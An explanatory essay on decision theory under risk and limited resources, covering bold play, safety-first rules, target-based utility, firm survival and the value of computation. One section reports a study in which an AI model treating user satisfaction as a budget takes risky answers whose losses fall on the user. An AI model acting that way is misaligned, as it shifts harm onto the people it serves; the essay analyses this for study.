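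Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility gives the original game a finite value. For someone with no other money, it is worth the same as a guaranteed £4. But if each further toss squares the prize, so that the game pays £4, £16, £256, £65,536 and so on, every possible result adds the same amount to the expected logarithm, and the sum is infinite again. Thorp (2006) notes that for every utility function with no upper limit, some version of the game has infinite expected utility. Peters's solution has the same problem, because it is equivalent to Bernoulli's.

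There may also be no best policy. Suppose the woman with the 60% coin can play for as many tosses as she likes and wants the highest expected wealth when she stops. Staking everything on one more toss always raises her expected wealth, so every plan to stop is worse than a plan to stop one toss later. But if she keeps staking everything and never stops, she is certain to lose it all.

### Predictable loss

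Even with only 20 tosses, staking everything leaves her with nothing in more than 99.99% of cases. This can make it seem that no sensible person would maximise expected wealth.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On expected utility, part 2* that accepting a likely loss can be reasonable. He prefers a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives to saving one life for certain, even though the gamble will probably save no one. Suppose a thousand people are drowning, and the certain option would save one of them at random. Each person then has a 0.1% chance of living under the certain option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so all of them would want the rescuer to gamble.

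He also argues that someone who would accept each of a series of moderate gambles should accept the long shot they combine into. If she prefers a coin flip for five lives to one life for certain, and a coin flip for fifteen to five for certain, she should also prefer two flips that save fifteen if both land heads to one life for certain. Otherwise, she would reject a plan even though she would willingly take each step when she came to it.

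The same reasoning applies to the 20 tosses. After 19 heads, the woman would have about £5.2 billion, and the plan would require her to stake all of it on a 60% chance of £10.5 billion. If she would accept that bet and every earlier one like it, then to be consistent she must accept the whole plan, with its 0.004% chance of success. If she would rather keep the £5.2 billion, the plan is wrong for her because further pounds are worth less to her by then, and she can reject it while still maximising expected utility.

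The examples also differ in what is at stake. The thousandth life plausibly matters as much as the first, but few people would get as much from their thousandth million pounds as from their first. Predictable loss is therefore a good reason to check whether a utility function fits the person, but it doesn't count against maximising expectations in general.

The harder cases involve utility with no upper limit. An agent with such a utility function would give up any certain fortune for any chance of a prize, however small the chance, if the prize is large enough. Carlsmith calls this fanaticism and regards it as a warning sign, which is one reason he is interested in bounded utility functions.

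A bounded function can still rise with every extra pound. One example is u(w) = w/(1 + w), where w is wealth as a multiple of the original £10,000. It equals one half at the start and approaches one as wealth grows. Someone with this function would never stake everything on a chance below 50%, whatever the prize. But she would care very little about differences between great fortunes. She would refuse to exchange £10 billion for £10 trillion if the exchange carried a two-in-a-million risk of losing everything.

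## Wealth targets and the risk of running out

A gambler has £25 and owes £100 to the mafia, who will kill her if she doesn't repay it. At a casino, she can stake any part of her money at even odds, as many times as she likes. She cares only about whether she reaches £100, so her objective is binary even though she pursues it by trying to get richer. Shepp (2009) uses a story like this to introduce a problem that Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage solved in 1965.

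### Bold and timid play

Suppose she wins each bet with probability 45%. If she stakes all £25 and wins, she has £50, and if she stakes that and wins again, she can repay the debt. Her chance of two wins in a row is 0.45², or 20.25%. If she instead stakes £1 at a time until she has £100 or nothing, her chance of success is

((0.55/0.45)²⁵ − 1) / ((0.55/0.45)¹⁰⁰ − 1)

which is about 3 in 10 million. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, calls these strategies bold play and timid play. A bold player stakes everything she has or the amount she still needs, whichever is smaller, while a timid player always makes the minimum bet.

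The difference arises because each pound she stakes loses 10p on average. If she plays until she has £100 or nothing, her expected final wealth is £100 times her chance of success. It is also £25 minus a tenth of her expected total stake. Under bold play she stakes £25 and then, 45% of the time, another £50, for an average of £47.50. This costs her £4.75 on average and leaves £20.25. Under timid play she makes about 250 bets on average, which costs her nearly all of her £25. In an unfavourable game, she should therefore stake as little in total as she can, which requires large bets.

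If she wins 55% of the time, each pound she stakes gains 10p on average, so she should stake as much in total as she can over all her bets. Bold play now succeeds 30.25% of the time, and £1 stakes succeed 99.3% of the time. In a fair game, the total staked makes no difference, and every strategy that ends with £100 or nothing succeeds 25% of the time.

Dubins and Savage's theorem also covers other odds. Suppose a bet pays r times the stake with probability w and otherwise loses the stake. If w(1 + r) ≤ 1, so that the bet is unfavourable or fair, no strategy gives a higher chance of reaching the target than bold play. The theorem assumes that the gambler can stake any amount she has, can play for as long as she likes, and faces the same bet and the same target throughout.

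*Bold Play is Optimal When the Trials are Unfair* outlines a proof for even odds, which only needs to show that she can never gain by making one different bet and then playing boldly. With £25, for example, staking £12.50 first would lower her chance from 20.25% to 19.1%. But with £37.50, she has a 31.4% chance whether she stakes all of it or only £12.50, which illustrates Shepp's remark that bold play is not the only optimal strategy.

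Later work tested how far the result depends on its assumptions. *Two-person red-and-black games with bet-dependent win probability functions* notes that bold play is still optimal at even odds if all stakes must be whole numbers. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) show in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that when the casino limits stakes, betting as boldly as it allows is optimal if the limit is the target divided by a whole number, such as £25 or £20 here, but not necessarily if it is £30. For a debt that grows with every bet, Chen et al. report in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* that bold play remains optimal in unfavourable games at even odds. It is not always optimal at other odds, even though a growing debt would seem to give the gambler more reason to hurry.

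She may also prefer to reach the target sooner, or have limited time. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) proves that bold play is still optimal for a gambler who prefers to reach the target sooner in an unfavourable game, if her chance of winning each bet is at most half and a win pays no more than the stake. A deadline can make bold play optimal even in a favourable game. With £25 and only two bets left, she has to stake everything each time and win both, even if her chance of winning each bet is 55%.

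Without a deadline, she can do better in a favourable game by making smaller bets. Staking 50p at a time raises her chance from 99.3% to 99.996%. If she can divide her money without limit, she can make success certain by always staking 10% of what she has, the Kelly fraction for this bet. Reaching her target this way takes about 280 bets on average. Under bold play, by contrast, only the ratio of her money to the target matters, as Virtual Laboratories' *Bold Play* points out. Having £250 and needing £1,000 gives the same chance as having £25 and needing £100.

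*Continuous-Time Red and Black* gives a general rule for a player whose fortune moves continuously. She should always choose the available option with the highest ratio of average gain to variance. Doubling a stake doubles the average gain but quadruples the variance, so it halves the ratio. Small stakes are therefore best in a favourable game. In an unfavourable game the ratio is negative, so halving it brings it closer to zero, and large stakes are best.

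All these rules require her to know whether the game is favourable. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that let a gambler who doesn't know her chance of winning do almost as well as one who does, whatever that chance is.

### Roy's safety-first rule

Investors can have targets too, such as the minimum they need to retire. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that an investor should put safety first by minimising the probability of a disaster, defined as final wealth below a chosen level. In *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) state the principle with the added constraints that the investor must stay within her budget and that her expected final wealth must be at least the disaster level.

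She can apply the rule even if she knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of her final wealth. If μ is above the disaster level d, Chebyshev's inequality implies that

P(final wealth ≤ d) ≤ (σ / (μ − d))²

This upper limit is lowest for the portfolio with the highest (μ − d)/σ. If final wealth is normally distributed, the same portfolio has the lowest actual probability of disaster. In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) notes that for normal returns the criterion is equivalent to the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of investment performance that divides the average return above a benchmark by the standard deviation.

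Suppose the values of two portfolios are normally distributed. The steady one has a mean of £10,500 and a standard deviation of £1,000, and the volatile one has a mean of £11,500 and a standard deviation of £2,000. If disaster means having less than £9,000, the investor has a 6.7% chance of disaster with the steady portfolio and 10.6% with the volatile one. If she needs £10,000, the chances are 31% and 23%, so under safety first she should choose the volatile portfolio. Needing more money is then a reason to take more risk, much as being in debt is a reason for the gambler to bet.

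The ratio can rank choices wrongly when returns aren't normal. With a disaster level of £9,000, an even chance of £10,000 or £11,000 has a ratio of 3, while an even chance of £10,000 or £20,000 has a ratio of only 1.2, because the larger prize raises the standard deviation. Yet neither can end in disaster, and everyone who wants more money should prefer the second. Pav adapts Roy's criterion to non-normal returns in a way that is consistent with first-order stochastic dominance, which rules out this mistake.

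Roy's rule treats missing the target by £1 as equivalent to losing everything, even when the person using it knows the exact probabilities. This makes sense for the gambler in debt to the mafia, but less sense for someone saving for retirement, who probably can't say to the nearest pound how much she will need.

### Expected utility as the chance of meeting a random target

A target can be uncertain. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, give the example of a firm that tries to meet its customers' requirements without knowing exactly what they are. They prove that maximising the expected value of a bounded utility function is equivalent to maximising the probability of meeting a suitable random target. Erio Castagnoli and LiCalzi had proved this in 1996 for agents who satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The later paper extends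 the result to Savage's conditions, under which an agent's probabilities, as well as her utilities, can be derived from her preferences.

The proof is short. Suppose utility never falls as wealth rises and has both an upper and a lower limit. We can rescale it to run from 0 to 1 without changing any choice. Now imagine a random target T that is independent of her final wealth W, and let the probability that T is at most w equal u(w). If W can take only finitely many values, then

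P(W ≥ T) = Σ P(W = w) × P(T ≤ w | W = w)

= Σ P(W = w) × P(T ≤ w)

= Σ P(W = w) × u(w) = EU

The second line follows because T is independent of W. The third uses the definition of T. Conversely, any independent random target defines a utility function, with u(w) equal to the chance that w meets the target.

For the gambler who needs exactly £100, utility is 0 below £100 and 1 at £100 or more. If the amount she needs is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, her utility from having £w is w/100 up to £100. Her £25 then has a 25% chance of being enough. In the casino where she wins 45% of the time, bold play would lower that chance to 20.25%, and she should not bet at all.

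The bounded utility function w/(1 + w), where w is wealth in units of £10,000, corresponds to an uncertain wealth target that is equally likely to be above or below £10,000 and has a 10% chance of being above £90,000. On a single toss of a coin with a 60% chance of heads, someone with £10,000 and this target should stake about 20% of her money, which raises her chance of meeting the target from 50% to 50.5%. Staking everything would lower it to 40%.

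Bordley and LiCalzi also use targets to explain attitudes to risk. If low targets are the most likely, each further pound adds less to the chance of reaching the target than the one before, so the agent avoids risk. If the target is most likely to be near her present wealth, she avoids risk when she stands to gain and seeks it when she stands to lose. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose.

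The theorem shows that a binary objective and a bounded scalar one can lead to the same choices between lotteries. Someone who sees only those choices can't tell whether a person values each extra pound less than the last or is trying to meet a requirement she is unsure of. But restating a scalar objective as a binary one doesn't make it more definite, because "as much money as possible" specifies neither the utility curve nor the distribution of the target.

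The theorem also does not show that people who want money really have a target. The target may be only a mathematical device, in which case nothing in the world would show whether they had met it. If the target is real, learning about it can change what they should do. For example, the gambler who might need any amount up to £100 should refuse to bet, but if she learns that she needs the full £100, she should play boldly. The theorem does not apply to unbounded utility functions, such as the logarithm of wealth when wealth can take any positive value.

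Attitudes to risk of the kind Buchak describes can also lead to different choices under the two objectives. Suppose a cautious person who squares probabilities can have a guaranteed utility of 0.4 or an even chance of 1 or 0. She values these at 0.4 and 0.25, and takes the guarantee. If she cares only about whether she meets the target, the same options are a 40% and a 50% chance of success, which she values at 0.16 and 0.25, so she takes the gamble.

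The target must also be independent of the options. Bordley and LiCalzi discuss an investor whose target return depends on inflation. Suppose she needs 5% if inflation is high and 1% if it is low, and the two are equally likely. One fund pays 6% when inflation is high and 2% when it is low, so it always meets her target. Another pays 2% when inflation is high and 6% when it is low, so it meets her target only half the time. Both funds have an even chance of paying 6% or 2%, so they have the same expected utility under any utility function over these returns. If high inflation is 4% and low inflation is zero, subtracting inflation solves the problem, because her target is then a real return of about 1% in either case.

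LiCalzi also suggests explaining the Allais paradox by letting the target depend on the context of the choice. Suppose that 2,500 dollars always meets the target and nothing never does. Preferring a certain 2,400 dollars to the lottery then requires 2,400 dollars to meet the target with a probability above 97.1%, while preferring a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34% chance of 2,400 requires a probability below that. Both preferences make sense if 2,400 dollars seems more likely to be enough when it is certain. But a target that changes with the options is no longer equivalent to a single utility function.

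### When running out ends the game

A trader may want to earn as much as possible, with no particular target, but she can't keep trading if she runs out of money. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study this problem for artificial agents in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. They build on survival bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards and must stop if its resources reach zero.

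In their model, rewards add to the agent's budget and losses reduce it, but never below zero:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + max(−bₜ₋₁, Rₜ)

Here bₜ is the budget after step t and Rₜ is the reward at that step. An agent with a budget of 10 that suffers a loss of 100 therefore loses only 10, and then has to stop. If it wants the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon, the value of having a budget of b at step t is

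vₜ(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) × vₜ₊₁(b′)

where the sum runs over the budgets b′ above zero that it might have next. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the first term limited liability. It encourages risk, because the agent doesn't bear the part of a loss that exceeds its budget. The second term is the value of surviving, which encourages caution, because an agent that has run out earns nothing more.

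Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, which is certain to add 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, while an extremely detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The expected rewards are

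- asking: 1
- moderate answer: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7
- extreme answer: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

The moderate answer is the best by this measure. With a budget of 10 and one step left, however, the assistant can lose no more than 10, and the expected rewards become

- asking: 1
- moderate answer: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8
- extreme answer: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9

The assistant should now give the extreme answer. With one step left, this is true for any budget below 50.

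Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with a large enough budget chooses whatever has the highest expected reward, because it can't run out before the end. With three steps left, a budget above 300 is certainly large enough for the assistant, since it can't lose more than 100 at each step. They also prove that the budget an agent needs falls as the end approaches.

With a small budget and a long horizon, the agent plays safe. For a safe action to be optimal, it is enough that its advantage in the probability of surviving the next step is at least

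(reward given up + gap between the best and worst future values) / best future value

For example, if the future is worth between 960 and 1,000 depending on the budget, and playing safe gives up 8 now, an advantage of 4.8 percentage points is enough. Future rewards grow with the horizon, but the gap between large and small budgets need not grow as fast, since an agent with a small budget may need only a few safe steps to build it up. Over a long horizon, a very small advantage can therefore be enough. The assistant with a small budget should ask for more detail until its budget exceeds 20, after which a single moderate answer that goes badly can't end the conversation. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculate that the risky action stops being optimal somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 steps.

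An agent with a small budget and a short horizon considers only possible gains, because it has almost nothing to lose and little future to protect. These gains contribute 9.5 to the expected reward of the extreme answer, 9 to that of the moderate one and 1 to that of asking. An agent becomes cautious when it has a small budget and a long horizon. In one sentence, the paper states instead that large budgets encourage caution, but this conflicts with its own result that an agent with a large enough budget maximises expected reward.

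### Losses that fall on someone else

The user may bear the whole loss of 100 from a bad answer, and would then still be better off with the moderate answer. Increasing the penalty to 1,000 would not help, because an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a safe alternative instead. If asking for more detail were worth more than 9, the assistant would ask.

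They prove that this method works if some available action shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one. They also claim that, without the option of asking, no change to the rewards could rule out the extreme answer at low budgets, but this is too strong. With a budget of 10 and one step left, changing the reward for mild dissatisfaction from −20 to 1 would make the moderate answer worth 9.1 and the extreme one 9. The assistant would then give the moderate answer, but it would also be rewarded for displeasing the user.

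A difference in horizons can cause similar trouble. A person may care about the next 200 steps while the agent plans for only 20, perhaps because planning further ahead takes too much computation. The agent may then take risks that it would avoid if it planned for all 200.

In an appendix, Jarne Ornia and colleagues compute optimal policies for the assistant and for a randomly generated problem with ten actions. In both, an agent with a small budget and a short horizon earns more than one would predict from the best action's ordinary expected reward, because it doesn't bear all its losses. Over longer horizons it earns less, because it has to play safe.

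They also gave language models a choice between two coins. A silver coin always pays $1, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The player starts with $1, and play stops if the money runs out. Assuming wealth can't fall below $0, choosing the golden coin first gives an expected final wealth of $6.88 over three rounds, compared with $6.50 for the silver coin. Over ten rounds, choosing the silver coin first is better, with an expected final wealth of $11 compared with $10 for the golden coin.

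All five models chose the silver coin for the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose the golden coin when the prompt allowed them as much computation as they needed, but the silver coin when it told them to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the silver coin.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as an illustration, not as statistical evidence. The results are also harder to interpret because the prompt doesn't specify whether a player who has only $1 and loses $10 still owes the other $9. If the player does, the silver coin is the right choice in both games. Gemini 2.5 Pro's printed reasoning treats the debt as cancelled in the three-round game but counts the full $10 loss in the ten-round game, so its correct answer in the longer game is not evidence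 that it properly weighed the value of survival.

The model has one resource and assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may have several resources, be uncertain about how the world works, and learn as they go. They also note that running out of budget is only one way for an agent to fail.

### Firms that maximise profit and firms that last

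*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail eventually, while other firms may last for ever. Economists have often argued nearly the opposite, that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit, since others will lose money or fail to attract investors. Armen Alchian made an early and cautious version of this argument in 1950, and Milton Friedman made a stronger one in 1953.

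In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm starts with some capital, earns uncertain amounts, and fails if its capital reaches zero. Its owner decides how much to pay out and when. They define profit as the expected total of these payouts, discounted at the market interest rate, because earnings that stay in the firm for ever are worth nothing to investors.

Keeping an extra pound in the firm makes failure less likely, but this protection becomes less valuable as capital grows. Once capital reaches the level where an extra pound in the firm is worth only a pound to investors, the owner should pay out anything above it. The firm's capital therefore never rises above that level, so a long enough run of losses is certain to ruin it eventually, and the expected time until ruin is finite.

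A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can escape this. If it earns m a year on average with variance s, pays out a constant w a year that is less than m, and starts with capital y, its chance of surviving for ever is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

Suppose a firm starts with £5 million, earns £1 million a year on average with a standard deviation of £2 million, and pays out £500,000 a year. It has a 71% chance of surviving for ever. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit-maximising owner of the same firm would pay out nothing until its capital reached about £8.4 million, and then pay out everything above that. Under this policy, the firm would fail after about 116 years on average.

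The profit-maximising owner's policy is still better for investors, because it makes the firm worth £16.4 million to them, while the steady payments are worth only £8.0 million. Her firm is also safer at first, because it pays out nothing until it reaches the limit. It eventually fails because, beyond that point, further protection against failure costs investors more than it is worth to them.

An owner who cares only about survival should pay out nothing and choose the projects with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, as in the continuous gambling problem. Dutta and Radner show that a profit maximiser chooses the same projects when capital is close to zero, but chooses those with the highest average earnings, whatever their variance, when capital is at its limit. The AI assistant, by contrast, was bold when it had little budget left. The firm has no fixed end date, and its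 capital changes continuously, so it can't suddenly lose more than it has left.

Dutta and Radner argue that the most productive firms can attract investors without maximising profit, because investors need only the market rate of return and these firms can still pay it. In the example, the steady payments are worth about £1.60 for each pound invested, so investors would accept them if other firms offered £1.50. They also describe an owner who gives investors their share of the profit-maximising payments and leaves her own share in the firm as a reserve.

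If new firms of both kinds keep entering, the share of profit maximisers among surviving firms tends to zero, but this can take a long time. Suppose ten profit maximisers and ten steady payers like those in the example start every year. On average, there would never be more than about 1,160 profit maximisers at once. About seven of each year's steady payers would last for ever, and these would take around 160 years to reach 1,160.

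The conclusion also depends on firms differing in productivity, or on investors being able to recover all their capital. If anyone could immediately copy the most productive firm, and starting a firm had costs that investors couldn't recover, competition could leave only profit maximisers with funding. Dutta and Radner also assume that refinancing a failed firm is too costly. If it isn't, a profit-maximising firm could survive by raising new money after each failure, although it would eventually close if refinancing became expensive enough. They leave open how takeovers would affect firms that build up large reserves.

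### Which traders survive

In a 1992 paper, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that when traders bet against one another and all save the same share of their wealth, the market favours those who maximise the long-run growth of their wealth, as Kelly recommended. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and the traders who bet on the correct side share all the stakes in proportion to their bets. In the long run, a trader who always puts 60% of her wealth on heads and 40% on tails gains on average about 2.3% per toss on someone who splits it 70–30. A trader who puts everything on heads loses it all the first time the coin lands tails.

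A trader can know the true odds and still not survive in this market. If she knows the chance of heads is 60%, but her attitude to risk leads her to put 75% of her money on heads and 25% on tails, she will lose out to a trader who wrongly believes the chance is 70% and splits her money 70–30.

In 2006 Blume and Easley reached a different result for traders who choose how much to save. They assumed limited total resources and complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event at every date. If two traders are equally patient but only one has correct beliefs, the other's share of consumption tends to zero, whatever their attitudes to risk. Efficient trade gives each trader more in events she thinks likely and less in events she thinks unlikely. In the long run, the mistaken trader gives the events that actually happen a far lower probability than the other trader does,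 so she has traded away nearly everything she would have received in them.

Blume and Easley also showed that these results can fail if some claims are impossible to trade. A trader who is too pessimistic about her future income might then survive because her mistake leads her to save more.

A trader's long-run share of consumption depends on patience as well as beliefs. If two traders have the same correct beliefs but one discounts the future more heavily, her share also tends to zero. She has made no mistake by her own objective, because she preferred to consume more at the beginning and gave up later consumption to do so.

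## Thinking time as part of the budget

The examples so far have mostly ignored the time, money or computation it takes to work out the best choice, which the agent could have used for something else. Suppose the saver with £10,000 can buy a decent fund that will earn £500, or pay an adviser £150 to find the best fund on the market, which will earn £600. Paying the adviser leaves her with a gain of only £450, so she should buy the decent fund, even though it isn't the best one available.

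Hansson and Mayer, in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, give the example of a general who has no battle plan and must ask one of two colonels to write one. One colonel needs three days to produce a brilliant and safe plan. The other can produce a somewhat risky plan in under three hours. If both plans already existed, the general would almost certainly choose the first plan. But he is choosing between colonels, and if he is short of time he should choose the second colonel.

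Hansson and Mayer also argue that an agent who values its time can't guarantee that it has found the best solution once the time spent finding it is counted. To prove that no other solution is better, it would have to examine the alternatives, and the time this takes would make its solution worse than the same solution reached directly. The agent could still reach the best solution by luck, but it wouldn't know that it had.

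### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is the improvement the agent expects it to make to the choice, minus what the computation costs:

VOC(c) = E[max U′(a)] − max U(a) − cost(c)

Here U(a) is the expected utility the agent now assigns to action a, and U′(a) is the expected utility it will assign to a after computation c. Each maximum is over the available actions. The agent can't predict U′ exactly, so it averages over the possible results.

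Suppose the saver can leave her money in a bank account that will earn £500 or buy a fund that is equally likely to earn £200 or £700. She has the fund's accounts but hasn't worked through them. The fund would earn £450 on average, so she would choose the bank. If she spent an hour on the accounts, she would know which figure is right, and would then earn £700 half the time and £500 otherwise. That averages £600, which is £100 more than the bank would pay. If her time is worth £30 an hour, the value of the computation is £70.

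If the fund could earn £490 at most, the hour would be wasted, because she would choose the bank whatever she found. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, applies this test to programs that play board games. His program ignores any position that can't change which move looks best. It keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then makes the move that looks best.

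The exact value of a computation depends on everything the agent might compute afterwards, and *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that this is generally too hard to work out. A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) point out in *Selecting Computations* that an agent using this shortcut tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change the agent's mind.

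One of their examples, with a penalty added for each simulation, shows how. A program has to choose between two moves. The first wins half the time. The second wins either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The program can simulate games that start with the second move, and the penalty for each simulation is equivalent to half a percentage point of winning chance. If the first simulation is a win, the second move's estimated chance rises to 5/9. One more simulation could at worst bring it back to 1/2, level with the first move, so under the shortcut that simulation is worth nothing and the program stops, even though two more losses in a row would make the first move the better choice.

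If the program always stops after one simulation, it wins 52.8% of the time, or 52.3% after deducting 0.5 percentage points for the simulation. If it continues until simulated wins and losses differ by two, it wins 55% of the time but runs 3.6 simulations on average, which leaves 53.2% after the same deduction for each simulation.

Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best policy, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. Knowing the second move's true strength would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 58.3%, so the program should run at most about 17 simulations on average. It may run many more in a particular game, because simulated wins and losses can keep cancelling out.

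### When to stop

Often an answer improves gradually as the agent thinks. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, use the example of a doctor who can refine a diagnosis while the patient waits. Suppose the quality of the decision after time t is 1 − e^(−t), and each unit of time costs 0.1. The net value is

1 − e^(−t) − 0.1t

After t units of thinking, further thought improves the decision at a rate of e^(−t). This rate falls to 0.1, the rate at which delay reduces the decision's value, at t = ln 10, or about 2.3. By the rule of equal marginal returns, the doctor should stop there, with a decision of quality 0.90, a loss from delay of 0.23 and a net value of 0.67. Thinking for another 2.3 units would raise the quality by 0.09, to 0.99, but lose another 0.23 to delay. After 10 units, the decision would be almost perfect, but the delay would have cancelled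 out its entire value.

More generally, if quality after time t is 1 − e^(−kt) and each unit of time reduces the result's value by c, the best stopping time is ln(k/c)/k when c is less than k. Otherwise the agent should act at once. In one of Horvitz and Breese's examples, k is 0.1 and each second of delay reduces the value by 0.04, so the agent should stop after 9.16 seconds. Doubling the loss per second cuts this to 2.23 seconds.

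The stopping rule changes if the objective is to meet a deadline. Let 1 − e^(−t) be the chance that the agent has found the right action by time t, and suppose it succeeds if it takes that action by time 5. There is no penalty for delay before then, so the agent should think until the deadline, which gives it a 99.3% chance of success, compared with 90% if it stopped at 2.3. If the action takes one unit of time, the agent should stop thinking at 4.

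An agent should stop thinking sooner if its deadline is unknown and comes without warning. If such a deadline arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 per unit of time, the agent should act after about 2.4 units, which gives it a 71.5% chance of success. If a bell rings at the deadline and the agent can act immediately, it should keep thinking until then, which raises its chance to 90.9%.

Sometimes thinking speeds up the work. Hansson and Mayer describe a robot that has to deliver a building's post in an eight-hour day, which includes the time it spends planning its route. Suppose the round takes 16 hours without a plan and 16/(1 + p) hours after p hours of planning. The robot finishes soonest if it plans for 3 hours, since the round then takes 4 hours, for a total of 7. But if it only has to finish within the day, any planning time between about 1.4 and 5.6 hours is equally good.

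### Satisficing

All these calculations require the agent to know how quickly thinking improves its choice. The economist Herbert Simon thought that people usually don't know this. In 1934–35 he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two bodies seemed to agree on their aims but kept disagreeing about how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. As Simon recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he had learned from his economics books that they should balance the marginal returns. They couldn't, because nobody could measure what another dollar would achieve in either use.

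Simon's alternative was satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets the level, without looking for the best one. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes this as giving outcomes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

Searching for a good enough option instead of the best one can greatly reduce the work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

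One objection is that someone selling a house would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that she may have to accept or reject each offer before she sees the next. He showed that the lowest price she should accept on any day is the average price she can expect if she waits. Suppose she receives one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the third. On the last day she accepts whatever she is offered, which is $15,000 on average. She should therefore accept $15,000 or more on the second day, so if she rejects the first day's offer, she can expect $16,250 on average. If she accepts the first offer only when it is at least that much, her expected price is about $16,950.

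With these numbers, the best policy is a form of satisficing with a calculated aspiration level. A rougher level does almost as well. If she accepts anything above $15,000 on either of the first two days, she can expect $16,875. But she can calculate the best levels only if she knows the distribution of offers. Simon's seller doesn't, so she starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. She may not end up near the best policy, and if she starts too high, she may turn down the best offer she will get.

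### Choosing computations and choosing programs

The statistician I. J. Good kept the aim of maximising, and in 1971 he defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality ignores those costs. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, interpret Good's definition as applying to one decision at a time. The agent considers every possible course of deliberation together with the action it leads to, and picks the combination with the highest utility. A chess program with a time limit for each move would examine whichever sequence of positions led it to the best move within the limit, but finding this sequence may be harder than choosing a move.

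Metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, can approximate this. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each step of a search as a decision like any other. At every step their program chooses the computation with the highest estimated value, usually assuming that no more computation will follow. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't hold in general.

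Even so, it worked well in Othello. Russell tested a later version against a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way. When the standard program looked six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games to two and examined about one sixtieth as many positions. Eight games is a small sample, and counting positions leaves out the time Russell's program spent deciding which ones to examine.

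Russell and Subramanian propose judging the whole program instead. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

where V is the expected utility that the program achieves on machine M in the set of environments E. The utility comes from what the agent actually does, including when it does it. A chess program that would find the perfect move long after its clock had run out scores as a loss.

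The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. Suppose a machine has a quick procedure that takes 1 second and gives an answer of quality 0.5, and a slow one that takes 5 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.9. If there is a deadline, the machine uses the best answer it has finished by then. If there is no deadline, it runs the whole program before acting. The table gives the value of three programs, with the uncertain deadline equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds.

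| Program | Deadline at 5 seconds | Delay costs 0.05 a second | Delay costs 0.12 a second | Uncertain deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Slow | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that in this kind of problem a single procedure is enough if the deadline is known or if each second of delay reduces the value of the answer by a fixed amount. If the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to get a rough answer first in case time runs out.

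A designer may not know what kind of time pressure the agent will face. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of one time step, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. Whatever the deadline turns out to be, this program, run on a machine four times as fast, will have an answer at least as good as that of the best program for that deadline. If delay makes an answer less valuable, the program also needs a threshold for when an answer is good enough to stop, which they call an aspiration level.

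### The regress objection

Deciding how long to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give that decision. An agent that has to make the best decision at every level before it acts will never act. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none in many settings because of the computation it takes. But some metareasoning can be better than either.

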